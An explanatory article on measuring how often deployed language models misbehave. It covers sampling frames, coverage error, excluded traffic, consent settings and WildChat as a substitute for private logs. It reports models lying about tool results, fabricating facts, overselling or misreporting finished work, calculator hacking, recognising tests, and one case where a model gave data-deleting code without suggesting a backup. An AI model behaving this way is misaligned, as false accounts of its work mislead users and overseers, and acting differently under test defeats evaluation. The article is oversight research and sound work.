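# Which AI deployment traffic prevalence studies can and cannot observe

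## What a measured rate of misbehavior covers

AI developers and outside researchers now try to measure how often language models misbehave in ordinary use. They usually sample logged conversations, have another language model (the judge) label each one for a defined behavior, such as lying about finished work, and report the behavior's prevalence, which is the share of conversations in which it occurs. The conversations come from deployment traffic, meaning the inputs and outputs of a model in real use rather than in tests or training runs. Researchers rarely, if ever, get all of this traffic. Some never reaches the developer, some the developer deletes or has promised not to study, and some the researchers discard for technical reasons.

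Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that GPT-5.4 lied about its tools in 206.8 of every 100,000 assistant turns (single replies by the model), or roughly one in 480. Lying about tools means misstating what a tool such as web search returned, or inventing a result.

The measured misbehavior rate covers only part of GPT-5.4's use. It comes from about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations between March 12 and 26, 2026, all with users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), requests from customers' own software, and any conversation with a file attached. The paper describes its estimates as most representative of the traffic that remained.

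In survey statistics terms, a prevalence study's target population is all the AI use about which researchers want to draw a conclusion, and its sampling frame is the part of that use from which they could draw their sample. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* traces coverage error to a mismatch between the two. For a prevalence study, this error is the misbehavior rate in the sampling frame minus the rate in the target population.

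Most problems with AI logs are undercoverage, where the frame lacks part of the target population. But a frame can also include items from outside that population. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models to take actions, several of the riskiest groups of actions looked like security tests rather than real work.

How much a gap in coverage matters depends on the claim being made. OpenAI's sampling frame fits claims about ordinary ChatGPT conversations among people who share their data, but it fits claims about high-stakes agentic use poorly. In such use, a model takes actions through tools over several steps, such as editing files or sending requests, and a mistake or unauthorized action would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. Much of that use presumably runs through coding agents, business contracts and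 customers' own software, all of which the researchers excluded.

### Routes of use

People reach a model by at least six routes, and the developer's view differs on each.

- A consumer application such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The provider runs the software and handles the whole conversation.
- A business plan, usually under a name like Team or Enterprise. The software is much the same, but a contract governs what the provider may do with the records.
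- The API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. The provider receives each request but does not see the product built around it. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same piece of work, or whether a financial trade that Claude ordered ever went through.
- A cloud reseller. The customer buys access to the model from a cloud company, and the records may stay with that company.
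- Open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer sees none of the use.
- The laboratory's own staff, whose sessions the company can sometimes study in more detail than a customer's, down to the state of the code at the time.

Coding agents such as Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code fall into several categories on this list, because people use them on personal subscriptions, at companies and inside AI labs.

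### From a conversation to an estimate

Suppose an accountant asks a model to reconcile two ledgers and post the corrections, and the model falsely reports that it has posted them. That report must pass through six steps before it can raise any published misbehavior rate.

Researchers can study an exchange only if someone logged it, they can get access to the log, and the log still exists when they ask for it. If the accountant's firm runs an open-weight model on its own server, no record exists outside the firm. If the firm buys access through a reseller, the developer may not be able to get the log either. Some business and API customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing, subject to stated exceptions. Their traffic is normally gone before a researcher could ask for it.

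The next step is permission, which removes users whose settings forbid the use of their conversations for improving models, and usually business plans and API traffic as well. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarizing usage without having people read the conversations, excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, along with those on zero retention. The paper says it left out business customers to study individual use, so at least part of this loss was a choice of subject. Anthropic's 2026 study did include API traffic, drawing on 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending an email.

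A study's filters can exclude traffic that researchers are permitted to study. Williams and colleagues dropped conversations with attachments because their pipeline could not process them. An accountant working with two ledgers would very likely attach both as files, so that conversation would be excluded. They also excluded employee traffic from their ChatGPT rates and used a sample of it only in a separate experiment with Codex.

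Anthropic's system groups similar conversations into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, so that nobody can identify a person or a small firm. This privacy rule is sensible and may barely change the overall percentages, but it keeps any task that only a handful of customers perform out of the results, however dangerous the task is.

The sample also has to include the conversation, which is mostly a matter of chance. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. Sampling more conversations makes it more likely that such a failure is included, but doesn't recover traffic that was excluded before sampling.

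Last, misbehavior counts only if the judge looks for it in the right place. In the OpenAI study, the judge labeled only the final assistant turn, so a false report earlier in the same record did not count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, counts misalignment only where the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back. This rule misses cases where a programmer silently rejects the output or repairs the code by hand. It would also miss the arguably worse case of an accountant who never notices the missing entries.

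### Turns, conversations, sessions and tool calls

Published rates also differ in what they count. OpenAI's figure is per turn. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted conversations. They found severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude.ai. One pattern they describe is validating a user's persecution narrative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts sessions, each a continuous piece of work between a user and an agent, including all messages and tool calls. It found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset of coding work. Anthropic's agent study counts single tool calls, and about 0.8% of those on its API appeared to be irreversible.

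These rates cover behaviors that are defined differently, and a session offers many more chances to misbehave than a turn does, so they don't show that coding agents are about nine times as dishonest as ChatGPT. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues counted 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, or about 59 per session, in a June 2026 sample of traffic from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

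If a behavior occurs in 0.1% of calls and, for simplicity, every session has exactly 59 calls, then between 0.1% and 5.9% of sessions contain the behavior. The share is 5.9% if no two bad calls occur in the same session, and 0.1% if every call in an affected session is bad. The per-call rate alone is not enough to determine where in that range the true session rate falls.

The unit of analysis also limits which behaviors a study can detect. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyzes whole sessions because a developer's complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. Anthropic cannot do this with API traffic. It can examine a tool call and the conversation history up to that point, but not the work that follows, so it may miss a false claim of success at the end. Sampling by tool call also gives long jobs with hundreds of file edits more weight than deployments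 that finish in a few actions.

### The size of the error

The arithmetic of coverage error is short. Let *u* be the uncovered share of the target population, counted in the same unit as the rate itself. Let *c* be the rate of misbehavior in the covered traffic and *m* the rate in the missing traffic. The true rate is then (1 − *u*) × *c* + *u* × *m*. A study with perfect sampling and a perfect judge would observe *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives

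observed rate − true rate = *u* × (*c* − *m*)

or, in words, the uncovered share times the difference between the covered rate and the uncovered rate.

Suppose the sampling frame covers 90% of traffic, and misbehavior occurs in 0.1% of the covered traffic and 1% of the rest. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%, and more than half of the incidents occur in the traffic that researchers cannot sample. They would publish a rate of 0.1%, about half the true rate.

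The error is zero if nothing is missing, or if the missing traffic has the same rate as the rest. If the missing traffic is milder, the published rate is too high. The US Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* describes the same problem for the American Community Survey, a large household survey whose results may be inaccurate if the people it misses differ from the people it reaches. The Bureau checks its coverage by dividing the survey's population estimate by an independent one. Williams and colleagues list what they excluded but don't say what share of all GPT-5.4 use it made up. Even a good estimate of that share would leave *m*, the rate in the missing traffic, unknown, and outsiders can at best put bounds on it.

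More data does not shrink the error. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations from the frame has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. A sample of a million reduces the margin to about 0.006 points, but the 0.09-point gap remains, so the narrower margin only adds confidence in a wrong estimate.

A larger survey can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* checks two surveys' estimates of how many Indian adults had received a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021 against figures from the country's vaccination portal. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while the one with 2,700 was off by 14%. Errors like these can come from who chooses to answer as well as from whom the survey covers. Still, a large sample doesn't guarantee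 an accurate estimate of AI misbehavior either, and AI researchers have no record of the true number of lies to check their estimates against.

Williams and colleagues argue that when researchers sample real conversations, coverage depends largely on how many they sample, plus the work of spotting misbehavior in them. This seems right for the consumer ChatGPT traffic they sample from, but a sample of that traffic, however large, includes no Enterprise or API traffic.

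A content platform is in a much easier position. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its rules. Pinterest logs views, so its sampling frame is the day's record of what people saw. The items are posts rather than private conversations, which removes much of the permission problem. Each day the system samples popular and suspicious-looking items with higher probability, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its selection probability to correct for the oversampling. A small constant in the formula keeps that probability above zero for every item in the frame, including new ones that have no risk score yet.

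A model developer could weight each conversation it is allowed to study by the inverse of its chance of selection. This works only where that chance is known and greater than zero. The chance is zero for conversations from users who opted out and for those on a customer's own server.

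## OpenAI's study of 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and the traffic it left out

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's misbehavior mainly to test whether they could forecast, before a model's release, how often it would misbehave in ordinary use. Their method, deployment simulation, replays real conversations with the new model in place of the old one. They tried it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Many of the forecasts were good, but the researchers made and checked them on the same filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic, so even a perfect forecast would not show how often a model misbehaves in the rest.

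### How deployment simulation works

The researchers start with logged conversations between users and a model already in use, such as GPT-5.2. They pick user messages uniformly at random and discard everything that follows the chosen message in each conversation. In the resampling step, the unreleased model, in this case GPT-5.4, writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior not yet on OpenAI's list, and the researchers add any that seem important. They then freeze the judge's instructions for each category and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast. After the release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model with the same instructions, and the researchers compare the two rates.

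For GPT-5.4, the list had 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, including lying about tools, inventing facts, and falsely claiming to work in the background. One category covered reasoning that identified the situation as a test.

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, which is one reason to start from real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and close to 100% of traditional evaluations as evaluations.

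Each simulation stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve. Stopping after one reply seems reasonable for a lie about a web search, which fits in a single reply, but it is harder to justify for an agent that makes a small mistake early in a job and spends the next 50 steps building on it.

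The sample covers only four models, with about 200,000 conversations from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in addition to the 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, so the study has no rates for ChatGPT's other models. The GPT-5.4 conversations come from a two-week window that opened seven days after the release, so they exclude the first week, when people were presumably trying out what the new model could do.

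For the earlier models, the typical misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the cause is hard to identify. A rate measured over two weeks in March may not hold in May.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Before deployment simulation, OpenAI relied partly on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Challenging-prompt scores exist for nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27, deployment simulation was right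 in 20 and challenging prompts in 16, so most of the advantage comes from the larger changes, and from a fairly small number of cases.

The forecast rates were fairly accurate too. Their median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have a forecast of 15 or about 7. The method did well on lying about tools, which rose from 65.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, close to the forecast of 198.2.

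However, for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2. Simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine.

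The researchers registered their first predictions for the GPT-5.4 test on March 6, before the model's release, and revised predictions on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 had been public for weeks by then, so the test was also not quite a forecast in the everyday sense. However, the researchers made the revised predictions without seeing the real outcomes, which they first looked at on April 21.

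The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

An error like this could have arisen because people talked to GPT-5.4 about different things than they had to GPT-5.2, or because the simulation differed from the live product. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversation openings from its own real traffic. The model and the conversations then matched, so any remaining gap had to come from the environment in which the model ran. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5× with a perfect environment.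 They suspect that they generated replies through different software from the live product's, and report that they have since fixed this.

This is encouraging for the method, since engineers can repair software more easily than they can predict what users will ask, but it doesn't address the traffic left out of the sample. If GPT-5.4 lied about tools ten times as often in API traffic as in the sampled chats, the forecast of 198.2 would look just as accurate, because the researchers checked it against a figure of 206.8 that also came from the sampled chats.

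### What each exclusion removes

Williams and colleagues claim to describe only the traffic that remained after filtering. They excluded seven groups of traffic, for different reasons. Two OpenAI help pages, *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*, explain which traffic the company may use for training. Comparing those terms with the exclusions shows which excluded traffic OpenAI had promised not to use and which the researchers could have studied.

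| Excluded traffic | May OpenAI use it to improve models? | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|
| Users who turned sharing off | No, with a few exceptions | Conversations of people who object to sharing |
| Temporary Chats | No, unless the user saves the chat and allows sharing | Conversations that people keep out of their history |
| OpenAI employees | The help pages don't cover this | Staff use of ChatGPT |
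| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Work inside organizations |
| API | Not unless the customer opts in | Products and automated systems that run on the model |
| Codex | Yes on personal plans, unless the user opts out | Agents that edit files and run commands |
| Conversations with attachments | Yes, if the user's settings allow it | Work on uploaded documents, spreadsheets and images |

Codex is probably absent because agents' work is hard to replay. A single coding job can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services as they stood at that moment. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to forecast. They tested a workaround on a sample of OpenAI employees' Codex work, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. Consent doesn't explain the absence, since OpenAI may train on an individual's Codex tasks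 unless that person opts out, much as it may with ChatGPT.

The study also left out conversations with attachments for technical reasons, which affects every subject. A question about a lease or a blood test is missing if the user uploaded the document instead of pasting in the text. The sample probably still contains most kinds of task but lacks the longer and messier documents.

Better software could therefore recover some of the missing traffic without anyone changing a privacy setting. The same is true of a little API traffic, since the study excluded all API customers, including those who opt in to sharing.

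OpenAI would need its customers' agreement to study most business traffic. By default, it does not train on data from ChatGPT Enterprise, Business, Edu or ChatGPT for Healthcare. Williams and colleagues name only Enterprise among their exclusions, but the consent rule presumably removes the other three. The healthcare product may be the most important omission, since a false claim to have checked a patient's record could do far more harm than a false claim to have checked a restaurant's opening hours.

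Leaving out employees may improve the estimate for the general public. People who build a chatbot probably spend some of their time trying to break it, and their conversations would add failures that ordinary users never see. But the exclusion seriously weakens any claim about how the model behaves inside OpenAI.

Temporary Chats are conversations that ChatGPT keeps out of the user's history. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company doesn't use them to improve its models, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves one, it becomes a regular chat under the user's normal settings. The study therefore leaves out the conversations that people chose not to keep, which may include a disproportionate share of medical, legal and sexual questions. Some of these conversations may also be complex, because a temporary chat can use plugins and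 customized versions of ChatGPT that send data to outside services.

The chats that remain can still lead to serious damage. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then used a model to assess whether ChatGPT was to blame. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows and didn't suggest a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone.

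The judge in Sheahan's study could recognize the harm because the user returned and described it. If the user had left instead, the log would have contained only a plausible macro. Deployment simulation has this problem with every reply it generates, because the reply goes to a judge and no user tries it and reports what happened.

### How rare a failure the study could detect

Besides making forecasts for known behaviors, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. That threshold comes from the sample size.

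The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behavior with at least 10 examples in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new behaviors and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one of them, which leaves a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold *θ* is then the lowest rate at which a behavior would turn up fewer than 10 times with a probability of at most 0.5%:

P[Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < 10] ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

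For a sample of *N* ≈ 700,000, this gives *θ* ≈ 0.00286%, or about one turn in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, so seeing it fewer than 10 times would be quite unlikely.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new. How reassuring that is depends on the assumption that the audit catches everything with 10 or more examples. The supporting evidence is a retrospective run on simulated GPT-5.1 traffic, which showed that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers one fairly common behavior.

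A judge needs fewer examples when the category is already known. OpenAI says it can measure the 20 known categories down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A behavior that rare would appear about once in each of the three smaller samples and three or four times in the GPT-5.4 sample, so any estimate near the limit is very rough.

A failure rate of one in 10 million conversations is far below either limit. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain 0.07 cases on average, so the chance of seeing even one is about 7%. To expect the 20 cases that the detection rule requires, the researchers would have to sample 200 million conversations and have a reasoning model judge them all.

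Rates this low can still mean many incidents when a product is popular. In a billion turns, a behavior just below the 0.00286% threshold would occur about 28,000 times, and a one-in-10-million failure about 100 times. Those 100 cases would matter a great deal if each were an agent wiping a company's records, but hardly at all if each were a clumsy joke.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies could oversample conversations that are more likely to contain problems, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. This requires a good way to predict which conversations those are. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sampling conversations where a problem is twice as likely would help only a little if the problem occurs once in 10 million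 conversations.

The researchers acknowledge that oversampling also can't find failures that depend on abilities or tools absent from the old conversations. The same limit applies to tools available only in the excluded products. For example, misuse of payment systems could be common among API customers and still have a rate of zero in the ChatGPT sample if the model had no access to a payment system there. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing for rare and severe risks and doesn't present deployment simulation as a replacement.

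### The consent settings in ChatGPT and Claude

The study used a ChatGPT setting about model training as its consent filter for research. OpenAI labels the setting "Improve the model for everyone" and turns it on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off and keep their chat history. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn it off, but only for the browser they are using.

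OpenAI applies an opt-out to new conversations, so if someone opts out in June, their conversations from May may still be usable. Williams and colleagues don't explain how they treated users who changed their minds. A parent may make the choice for a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

The setting also has exceptions. If an opted-out user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. These conversations would be a poor sample for measuring prevalence, since people tend to rate replies that pleased or annoyed them. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work. On personal accounts, it may use the content of Daybreak sessions to improve its models even when the user has turned sharing off, which gives it more access to this high-stakes activity than to ordinary chats.

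Codex has a separate setting for the environment, the additional context in which the agent works, and changing the ChatGPT setting does not change it. A study of personal Codex use could therefore have a user's permission to read the conversation but not to use the environment. Without looking at the files, it is often hard to tell whether an agent's account of a repair is true.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of AI developers' privacy policies, notes that until September 2025 Anthropic trained on Claude conversations only if the user had explicitly opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) replaced this default with a required choice for every consumer. New users choose when they sign up, and existing users could not continue after October 8, 2025 without choosing.

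Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes this arrangement as opt-out because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting, while Anthropic presents it as a decision users make for themselves. The difference matters for coverage because a setting that is on by default includes many people who have never thought about it, whereas a compulsory question makes everyone give some answer, even if many click through it without reading.

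Anthropic's new terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code on those accounts, but not Claude for Work, government and education customers, or the API. Anthropic keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. If researchers noticed a new kind of deception in December and wanted to know whether it was already happening in June, they could look for it among users who allowed training, but the ordinary records of the others would be gone.

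When a Claude user turns off the model improvement setting, Anthropic stops using that person's stored and new chats in future training runs. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, it may still use conversations for safety research if its safety classifiers flag them. These conversations are a badly skewed sample of opted-out users' chats, so researchers could use them to show that a certain failure happens among those users, but not how often. They would also miss any failure that the classifiers don't recognize.

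Claude also has Incognito chats, which Anthropic doesn't use to improve Claude, whatever the user's general setting, according to *Is my data used for model training?* The data Anthropic may use includes material from Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, so it covers some agentic use. It excludes the raw content of connectors such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. A study under the same terms might include Claude's summary of a contract but not the contract, so a judge would struggle to tell whether the summary was accurate or invented.

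Other companies offer less choice. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* reported in 2025 that Microsoft let users opt out, while Google and Meta gave them no clear way to do so. A company that gives users no way to refuse can include more of them in its sampling frame, so weaker privacy may produce a more complete estimate of misbehavior.

Changes in these terms can also be mistaken for changes in a model. Under the old rule, a study of Claude conversations would have covered only people who had volunteered their data. The same study a year later would cover everyone who had agreed when asked. If the misbehavior rate rose, part of the increase could come from the new mix of users. Williams and colleagues mention that privacy updates can change which conversations are available for resampling.

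### How many people opt out

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of users who opt out, or those users' share of traffic. The closest figure comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who talk to chatbots for emotional support. Among participants who were shown a training opt-out, 14% reported using one in earlier emotional conversations.

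The 14% figure is a weak guide to ChatGPT as a whole. It relies on people's memory and concerns one kind of conversation, in which users might be more careful than usual. It is also a share of people, not of turns. Those who opt out could account for well over 14% of the traffic if they are heavy users, or much less if they use chatbots warily.

The setting also doesn't closely reflect people's wishes. In the same study, the most common concern about the opt-out was confusion over how training works. Participants were also less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one that let them delete their data. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) notes that some users may not know they can opt out.

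Yet *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they considered it more sensitive than their email. If roughly 14% of users opt out, many people who regard their chats as sensitive are still in OpenAI's sample. The sample therefore probably includes many private and emotional conversations, which improves coverage, but a user's presence in it is weaker evidence of consent.

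### Whether opted-out users differ

Nobody seems to have compared misbehavior rates between users who share their data and users who don't, and the consent rule makes the comparison difficult. The rate could be higher among users who opt out. Lawyers and doctors, for example, may opt out because they handle confidential material, and they may give the model harder tasks with more room for false claims. The rate could also be lower, because people who opt out may know more about the technology and write clearer instructions, leaving less room for the model to make false claims.

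Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because they often need patients' consent to use their records. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho, Duffett and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 17 studies that compared patients who took part with those who did not. The groups differed in characteristics such as age, sex and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied from study to study, so a reader could not have inferred the direction of a study's bias just from knowing that it required consent.

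A later review, *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), found more of a pattern. Where patients had to opt in, those who agreed were more likely to be male, and had more education and higher incomes. Opt-out procedures produced less bias and much higher participation. In the one study that used both, 21% of people took part under opt-in and about 96% under opt-out.

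ChatGPT's default works like an opt-out, so consent may bias the data less than it did under Claude's old opt-in rule. But this is only an analogy to the medical studies, which compared patients' characteristics, and nobody knows how a chatbot user's age or income relates to how often the model lies to them.

Suppose, for illustration, that opted-out users account for 14% of otherwise eligible ChatGPT turns. If the rate of lying about tools in those turns were twice the published 206.8 per 100,000, the combined rate would be about 236. If it were half the published rate, the combined rate would be about 192. Either way, the published figure would be off by less than 15%, which is small compared with the errors in many of the forecasts.

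Only a much larger difference would change the estimate substantially. If the rate were ten times as high among opted-out users, the combined figure would be about 467, more than double the published one. A gap that wide seems unlikely for an everyday failure such as misreporting a web search. It is more plausible for a rare failure that occurs mostly in confidential work, where people have the strongest reasons to opt out.

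## WildChat: public chat logs as a substitute for private traffic

The misbehavior rate among opted-out users remains unknown, but OpenAI has measured the error from substituting one body of traffic for another in a different case, where both rates are known. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) estimated misbehavior rates for OpenAI's models from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared them with rates from ChatGPT's real traffic.

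In the coverage error formula, *u* is 1 here because WildChat contains none of the recent ChatGPT conversations that the researchers want to describe. So the error is the WildChat rate minus the ChatGPT rate. The result matters most to people outside AI companies, who can't get private logs and have to use something like WildChat.

### Whose conversations WildChat contains

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and were hosted on Hugging Face Spaces, part of a site where developers share AI models. The dataset contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with over 2.5 million turns in total.

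Everyone in the WildChat dataset had explicitly agreed to the release of their chats with identifying details removed. Requiring this consent filters users much more strongly than ChatGPT's training setting, which is on by default. People with confidential material, such as a lawyer reviewing a client's contract, had good reason to use another service.

Hugging Face also seems to have attracted an unusual set of users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger version of the dataset, with conversations from about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Among people who used the chatbots on ten days or fewer, creative writing accounted for 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% in Copilot, programming for 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel for 0.6% and 3.2%. As a group, WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and Hicke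 and Tomlinson conclude that the dataset doesn't represent typical use.

Copilot isn't a neutral baseline either. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the study period and 49% at the end, probably a larger share than in a chatbot not connected to a search engine. Still, the gap in creative writing is so large that a different baseline probably wouldn't remove it.

Newer WildChat conversations may not be a better substitute. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but its later months contain bursts of what looks like API traffic, with huge numbers of prompts that follow the same template for tasks such as translation. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onward to avoid most of it. OpenAI used the original version, for which collection had ended by then.

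Researchers often narrow the dataset further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering the full range of how people use AI, but it draws its sample of 100,000 only from the 478,498 English conversations, which are fewer than half of the total. It also excludes conversations labeled adversarial or explicit in the dataset. A failure rate from this sample therefore describes only part of WildChat's traffic, which already came from an unusual group of users.

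An excess of heavy users might even help a study of high-stakes use, since Copilot's heaviest users used it for more complex and more professional tasks. But most WildChat conversations are very short. In OpenAI's sample, about 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### The test against ChatGPT traffic

The researchers drew about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat and had a recent model write a new final reply to each, as in the resampling step of deployment simulation. A GPT-5 Thinking judge labeled the replies, and the researchers compared each resulting rate with their best estimate of the same model's rate in ChatGPT traffic.

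OpenAI has published two sets of results, whose figures can't be mixed because they cover different models and slightly different lists of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Sheahan and Carroll also tested GPT-5 and o3, an earlier reasoning model.

Across the three models in the paper by Williams and colleagues, estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. Each error is the larger rate divided by the smaller. The WildChat result is surprisingly good for conversations that were two to three years old and began with much weaker models.

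WildChat was less useful for choosing between similar models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll report a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and production rates for their five models. Some of that correlation would appear with almost any traffic, because the rates span four orders of magnitude and some failures are consistently far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns but produced extremist content in only 4.6.

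Ranking the models correctly within a single category is a harder test for WildChat. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Individual estimates could still be far off, with 95% of them falling within a factor of about 11 in either direction.

Outside researchers also generally can't see a model's raw reasoning. To measure the effect of this, OpenAI repeated the analysis with the reasoning hidden from the judge. In the three-model study, the average error across the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the five-model study, it rose from 3.6× to 4.0×, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

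A judge who sees only the model's reply will unavoidably miss some information. Under OpenAI's definition, a model fabricates a fact only if it presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. From the reply alone, a judge can notice that a claim is false but can't tell whether the model invented it or was mistaken.

OpenAI could also run the models with the same safety systems on both sides of the comparison. Most outsiders can't, because they would normally reach the model through the API, without all of ChatGPT's surrounding software. Differences in software caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, so outsiders' errors would probably be larger. Outsiders' forecasts might also be worse for other companies' models. Williams and colleagues note that WildChat may be especially predictive for OpenAI's models because it consists of ChatGPT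 conversations.

### Why the agentic categories did worse

Sheahan and Carroll tracked 19 categories and picked out six as most closely connected to agentic use: misrepresenting work completion, promising background tasks, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking, and concealing uncertainty. The other 13 are mostly kinds of harmful content.

Raw multiplicative errors for the six agentic categories were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. The six also scored significantly worse on a measure that allows for chance variation in counts of rare events.

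The figure of 37 probably doesn't describe a typical estimate. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so if the average error for the six categories was 37 times that of the others, it was at least 37. Yet Sheahan and Carroll also give an average error of 3.6× across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The two figures are compatible only if the researchers averaged in different ways. A few very large errors can dominate an ordinary average, but they have much less effect on an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Most likely, a few estimates were off by factors in the hundreds or more, while many others were reasonable.

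A miss that large could happen if WildChat conversations rarely give a model reason to use tools. Suppose the model lies about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns, but in only 1 of every 100,000 replies to WildChat conversations. The WildChat estimate would then be 200 times too low, and a researcher who had only that estimate would think the problem had almost disappeared.

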